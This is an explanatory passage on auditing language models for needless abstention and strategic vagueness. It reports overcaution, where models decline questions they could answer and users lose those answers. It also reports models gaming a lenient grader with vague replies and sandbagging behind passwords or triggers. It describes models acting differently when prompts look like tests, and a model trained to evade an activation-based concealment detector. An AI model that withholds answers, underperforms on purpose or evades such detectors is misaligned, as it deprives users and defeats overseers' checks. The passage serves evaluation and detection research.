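Studies that force a model to answer questions it has declined have had very different results. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026), Qwen3-8B answered questions using retrieved documents. When forced to answer questions it had declined, it was right 11 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent on questions it had chosen to answer, so most of those abstentions were reasonable. By contrast, the small model that stopped answering in Che and colleagues' experiments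 could still get about 95 percent of the easy questions right.

*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces some noncommittal answers to the prompt and others to genuine uncertainty. The researchers gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite logic problems whose answer was always true or false. When "Unknown" was added as a third option, the models chose it 34.5 percent of the time and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. When the option was removed again, the models correctly answered about 66 percent of the problems on which they had chosen "Unknown".

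That figure needs correcting, because guessing alone would get half of them right. If the model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest with a chance g of being right, its forced accuracy P is k + (1 − k)g, so

k = (P − g) / (1 − g)

With two options, a forced accuracy of 66 percent means the model answered about 32 percent of the questions correctly without guessing. With four options, it would mean about 55 percent. For questions with no options, such as a person's birthplace, lucky guesses are usually rare enough to ignore.

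Ling and colleagues call the 32 percent a strict lower bound on the share of needless abstentions. That is too strong, because the formula assumes that the model either knows an answer or has no idea. A model that was 66 percent sure of every answer would have the same forced accuracy, but it should have answered every problem if the error penalty were L = 1 and none if it were L = 3.

Asking the models why they had abstained did not help. In at least 94.6 percent of cases, the reason given was that the problem was unanswerable, although every problem had an answer.

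### Comparing each answer with the threshold

An audit has to compare a model's accuracy when forced to answer questions it would decline with the threshold for answering, not with zero. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trained models with different penalties for errors, then checked how well a model trained with no penalty answered the maths problems they declined. The unpenalised model got 88.5 percent of all the problems right, but only 33.6 percent of those declined by the model trained with a penalty of L = 1. That penalty sets a threshold of 50 percent, so declining those problems was better on average than answering them.

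The model trained at L = 10 declined about a third of all the problems. The unpenalised model got 75.2 percent of the declined problems right, which is below the 91 percent accuracy needed to justify answering at L = 10. Declining them all was therefore better than answering them all, which would have lost about 1.7 points per problem.

Average forced accuracy can still hide needless abstentions. If it is 75 percent, every answer may have been 75 percent likely to be right, and the model should have declined them all. Or three quarters of the answers may have been certain to be right and the rest certain to be wrong, so three quarters of the abstentions were needless. The audit therefore needs an estimate of how likely each answer is to be right, for example from a confidence score that the developer has recalibrated on other marked questions.

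Low forced accuracy can hide needless abstentions too. With one of Moon's prompts and a 50 percent threshold, OLMo 3 7B abstained on 483 of 500 questions. Its forced answers to those were right only 32 percent of the time, which seems to justify the caution. But that is still about 155 right answers withheld. Across the 12 models, a filter based on recalibrated confidence released 46 percent of the answers to the same 500 questions, and 71 percent of those were right. (Moon recalibrated on those same questions, so the filter would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.)

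The developer can also work out what threshold the model seems to be using. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts abstention from the confidence in the forced answer. In its simplest form, with c as the confidence, the probability of abstaining is

1 / (1 + e^(−(a + bc)))

The model is equally likely to answer or abstain when c = −a/b. If a were 9 and b were −10, that point would be 90 percent. If a threshold of 75 percent best balanced the harm of wrong answers against the harm of abstaining, the model would be too cautious.

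In the four main models the researchers tested, confidence predicted abstention far better than features of the question such as its topic. The researchers also altered the internal activations of one model, Gemma 3 27B. Pushing the activations towards high confidence made the model abstain less, and pushing them towards low confidence made it abstain more. This is good evidence that real doubt causes many abstentions. However, the researchers falsely told the models in the prompt that some questions might have no right answer, and added that it was better to be safe than sorry. The confidence thresholds they measured may therefore be higher than in ordinary use.

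### A worked example

Suppose a developer audits a model on 1,000 questions about medicines, with L = 3, which gives a threshold of 75 percent. The questions have no answer options, so lucky guesses are rare. The model answers them under two prompts that differ only in how they describe the grader. The strict grader gives vague replies no points, and the lenient grader gives them 0.8. The developer also forces the model to give an answer to every question under both prompts. The figures in this table are invented.

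| Invented figures | Strict grader | Lenient grader |
|---|---|---|
| Noncommittal replies | 150 (15%) | 400 (40%) |
| Forced accuracy on all questions | 80% | 80% |
| Forced answers right where the reply was noncommittal | 60 of 150 (40%) | 280 of 400 (70%) |
| Replies withheld above the 75% threshold | 20 | 230 |
| Errors among committed answers | 110 of 850 (12.9%) | 80 of 600 (13.3%) |
| Points, with noncommittal replies worth 0 to the user | 410 | 280 |

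The model's forced accuracy stayed at 80 percent under the lenient grader, so it was no less able to answer the questions. It gave 250 more noncommittal replies, and it could have answered 220 of those questions correctly. Users would have lost 130 points in total. A developer who tracked only the error rate among committed answers would have seen almost no change.

Only the description of the grader changed, so it caused the difference. But the table doesn't show that the model worked out which reply would score best. It might have just matched the relaxed tone of the lenient prompt. The table also doesn't show how the model answers users, who don't describe a grader. And a forced answer doesn't prove that the model had already reached that answer when it gave the vague reply, because the demand for an answer may have led it to reason further.

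The conclusion would be different if the second prompt had instead raised the penalty L from 3 to 9, which would raise the threshold to 90 percent. Answering the extra 250 questions would then earn 220 points and lose 270, so the model would have been right to withhold those answers. A higher noncommittal rate is a fault only if the withheld answers were above the threshold that applied at the time.

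### Changing only the incentive

Few studies have changed only the incentive. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave the open model GPT-OSS-20B the same maths problems under two prompts, one that praised caution and hedging when unsure and one that praised confident, concise answers. They collected 24 replies for each prompt at each of two reasoning levels.

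The model hedged three or four of 24 replies when the prompt praised caution, and one of 24 when it praised confidence. It made four confident errors when the prompt praised caution and eight when it praised confidence. At medium reasoning, accuracy was 62.5 percent under both prompts. At high reasoning, it was 79 percent under the prompt that praised caution and 67 percent under the other, a difference of three answers.

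The differences are in the expected direction, but they amount to only a few replies and could easily be due to chance. The cautious prompt also explicitly invited hedging, so a model that hedged more was partly following the prompt. Ahmed and colleagues did not make the model answer the problems it hedged on, so the results can't show whether it could have answered them correctly.

Moon's much larger experiment shows that wording alone can strongly affect abstention. At a threshold of 75 percent, average abstention rose from 20 to 91 percent when the prompt included one more line, an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". With that line in place, abstention should have increased as the threshold rose from 50 to 90 percent, but it fell by 0.8 percentage points. A developer who rewrote the prompt when changing the penalty could easily mistake the effect of the new wording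 for a response to the penalty.

To guard against this, the developer can change only the number in the sentence. They can also add a control prompt with a new sentence of similar length and tone that is unrelated to scoring. If the control raises the noncommittal rate as much as the lenient grader does, the points were not the cause.

Moon also used a check that needs no answer key. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 50 percent but answers it at 90 percent can't be applying the threshold to a fixed estimate of its own accuracy. Without the added line, the models were inconsistent in this way on an average of 13.5 percent of questions, and the worst model on 40 percent.

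### Telling habit from strategy

A model that is noncommittal out of habit will stay noncommittal however its answers are scored. In Ling and colleagues' experiment, offering an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" in place of "Unknown" had nearly the same effect. One model wrote that it would choose "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. No points were at stake, so the models were probably reacting to the presence of a third option. Still, they picked "Unknown" for 85 percent of the problems that had no answer, so they were not choosing it blindly.

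In the worked example, a strategic model would maximise its score by switching from definite to vague replies mainly on questions where its confidence was between 75 and 95 percent. Under the lenient grader, committing scores more than a vague reply only above 95 percent confidence, because p − 3(1 − p) exceeds 0.8 only when p exceeds 0.95. Under the strict grader, the cutoff is 75 percent. A model responding to tone would probably become vaguer at every confidence level, including on answers it was almost certain of. The developer should also swap the graders back to see if the replies become definite again.

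This test can miss a habit that a model learned from its grader during training, as Yue and Vance's models did. To trace such a habit to its cause, the developer has to retrain the model with a different grader.

A trained habit of abstaining can also depend on the wording of the prompt. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to abstain below given thresholds, and at a threshold of 75 percent the model answered only 1 percent of questions. Adding a line that asked for a reply of a few words raised this to at least 93 percent. The audit should therefore include the short, untidy prompts that users write, as well as carefully worded ones.

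Evaluation awareness, a model's tendency to behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, makes all of these comparisons less reliable. A model might commit to answers more readily during the audit than it does with users, which would make the problem look smaller. The grader swap is especially vulnerable because describing a grader makes it clear that the prompt is a test.

Ahmed and colleagues found that exam-style wording made GPT-OSS-20B write much longer reasoning, with only small and inconsistent gains in accuracy. Those prompts also included an instruction to show working, so the extra length is weak evidence that the model recognised a test. But the results show that a test prompt can change how a model replies without much effect on its accuracy.

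Developers can make an audit better reflect ordinary use by drawing its questions from real users and comparing its results with ordinary logs. If the noncommittal rate is 15 percent in the audit and 40 percent for similar questions in the logs, the audit has missed whatever makes the model noncommittal in ordinary use. Changing the audience, such as by describing the user as a nurse in one prompt and a patient in the other, avoids mentioning a grader. But the right threshold for committing to an answer can also depend on the audience, so the developer needs to set one for each.

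### Reading a withheld answer from activations

A developer learns little from forcing an answer if the model will also give wrong answers on purpose. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) instead looks for the answer in the model's internal activations. The method adapts a forensic test in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and checks for a stronger response to the true one.

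Dingeto starts with multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. For each option, the method records the activations at the option's last token. It subtracts the average for the wrong options from the activations for the right one, then averages these differences over all the questions. The result, w, is a direction in the model's activations associated with recognising a right answer. On a new question, each option j with activations x_j gets the score

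r_j = x_j · w

The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. The option with the highest score is the one the model seems to recognise. Ten questions were enough to find a useful direction in the main model, Gemma 2 9B.

Dingeto told eight models from five families to give answers that contradicted what they knew. The method identified the right option 70 to 87 percent of the time on questions the models knew and 28 to 40 percent of the time on questions they did not, which is close to the 25 percent expected by chance. Adding the direction w to the activations of a wrong option made Gemma choose that option 19 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent for random directions. Gemma therefore seems to use this signal when it answers.

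Dingeto flags concealment without an answer key by subtracting the score of the option the model chose from the highest score. A large gap suggests that the model recognised one option and gave another. The table shows how well this gap separated concealed answers from unknown ones, measured by AUROC.

| Model | Activations | Outputs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to answer wrongly unless a trigger is present | 0.72 | 0.65 | – |
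| Locked behind a password | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Suppressed by a safety technique called circuit breaking | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

A related score reached 0.78 on trivia questions without answer options. These results are useful but not good enough to judge a single reply, and for two of the three models, using the outputs alone worked about as well.

The method is less suited to vague replies. Dingeto mostly tested wrong answers, and defined concealment as choosing a wrong option on a question whose answer the model knows. A vague reply chooses no option, so there is no second score to subtract. The developer could use the highest score alone, as Dingeto did for trivia, but that would need its own test. Recognising the right option among four is also easier than producing the answer unaided, and recognising it doesn't show that the model was more than 75 percent sure.

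A model can also learn to evade the method. Dingeto trained one to hide its recognition signal, and the readings fell to the level of questions whose answers the model doesn't know, even though it could still answer when given its trigger. Training against the detector would therefore make it useless. Dingeto's detector also needs a copy of the model from before the suspect training, which an outside auditor may not have.

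### Using a model to spot vagueness

Developers with millions of replies to sort will want a language model to do it. Srivastav and colleagues, who include strategic vagueness in their list of ten hidden intentions, tested how well language models detect it. They instructed small models to be vague about one subject and answer normally otherwise, which produced about 400 replies, half of them vague. They gave some of the judge models a description of strategic vagueness and asked others only whether a reply contained any kind of manipulation.

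| Judge | Told about vagueness: missed | False alarms | Asked about any manipulation: missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 12% | 0.5% | 12% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 0.5% | 96% | 1.5% |
| o3 | 51% | 0% | 100% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 0% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1% | 90% | 1% | 96% |

Most judges did much better with the description. Even with it, GPT-5.4, the newest model in the table, missed more than half of the vague replies. When it received the descriptions of all ten intentions at once, it missed 97 percent. None of these judges is a leading model today. Newer models may do better, but a developer shouldn't assume they will, because GPT-5.4 did worse than the older GPT-4.1.

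The researchers deliberately made the vagueness obvious, so subtler cases are probably harder. People found the category difficult too. Three annotators' labels had an agreement score of 0.59 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), although their majority verdict was right on all 40 replies they checked.

Even an accurate judge could do only the first step of the audit, which is to find the vague replies.

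### When most flags are wrong

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose 1 percent of replies are needlessly noncommittal. A detector catches 90 percent of them (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95 percent of the other replies (its specificity). Out of 10,000 replies:

- 100 are needlessly noncommittal, and the detector flags 90 of them.
- 9,900 are not, and the detector flags 495 of them.

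Only 90 of the 585 flags, or 15 percent, are correct. For half the flags to be correct, the detector would have to clear about 99.1 percent of the replies that should not be flagged.

The developer can raise the share of flags that are correct by applying the detector only to noncommittal replies. If these make up 15 percent of all replies, about one in 15 of them is needless, and 56 percent of the flags would be correct if the detector's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. Those rates might not hold, because the remaining replies are harder to tell apart. Making the model answer each flagged question would then remove many of the remaining false alarms.

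Small tests make these calculations unreliable. With the description of vagueness, GPT-4.1 caught 77 percent of the vague replies and wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of the others. If 1 percent of replies were vague, 61 percent of its flags would be correct. But the 0.5 percent was a single reply out of 205, and a second false alarm would have lowered the share of correct flags to 44 percent.

### Which figures to publish together

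One measure is easy to improve at the expense of another. Ahmed and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-20B for references to research papers and let it say it was unsure. It scored 100 percent under lenient marking, but about three quarters of its replies contained no reference. Leaving references out may have been the right choice for a model with no search tool, which might otherwise have invented them, but nobody could tell from the score.

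In Wilcox and colleagues' test on Arctic research, the model they call ChatGPT Astra was right on 54 percent of the questions it answered, while the other seven models were right on 26 to 38 percent. But it abstained on 63 percent of the questions that had a right answer among the options. Publishing only one of these figures would make it look like either the best or the worst of the eight models.

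A developer should publish these together:

- the shares of replies that commit, hedge informatively, abstain and stay vague
- the error rate among committed answers
- forced accuracy on the noncommittal replies, with the accuracy that guessing would achieve
- the number of answers withheld above the threshold, with the penalty and refusal cost behind that threshold
- the change in each figure when only the grader, audience or penalty changes, measured on the same questions
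- the error rates of whatever graded the replies, checked against human labels

*Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) uses a measure called abstain accuracy, which combines some of these. It is the share of questions on which the model either answered correctly or declined when its answer would have been wrong. In the worked example, it falls from 83 percent under the strict grader to 64 percent under the lenient one, so it reflects a change that the error rate does not. But it penalizes withholding a right answer as much as giving a wrong one. For questions about medicines, the developer should publish the two counts separately so that readers can decide how heavily to penalize each.
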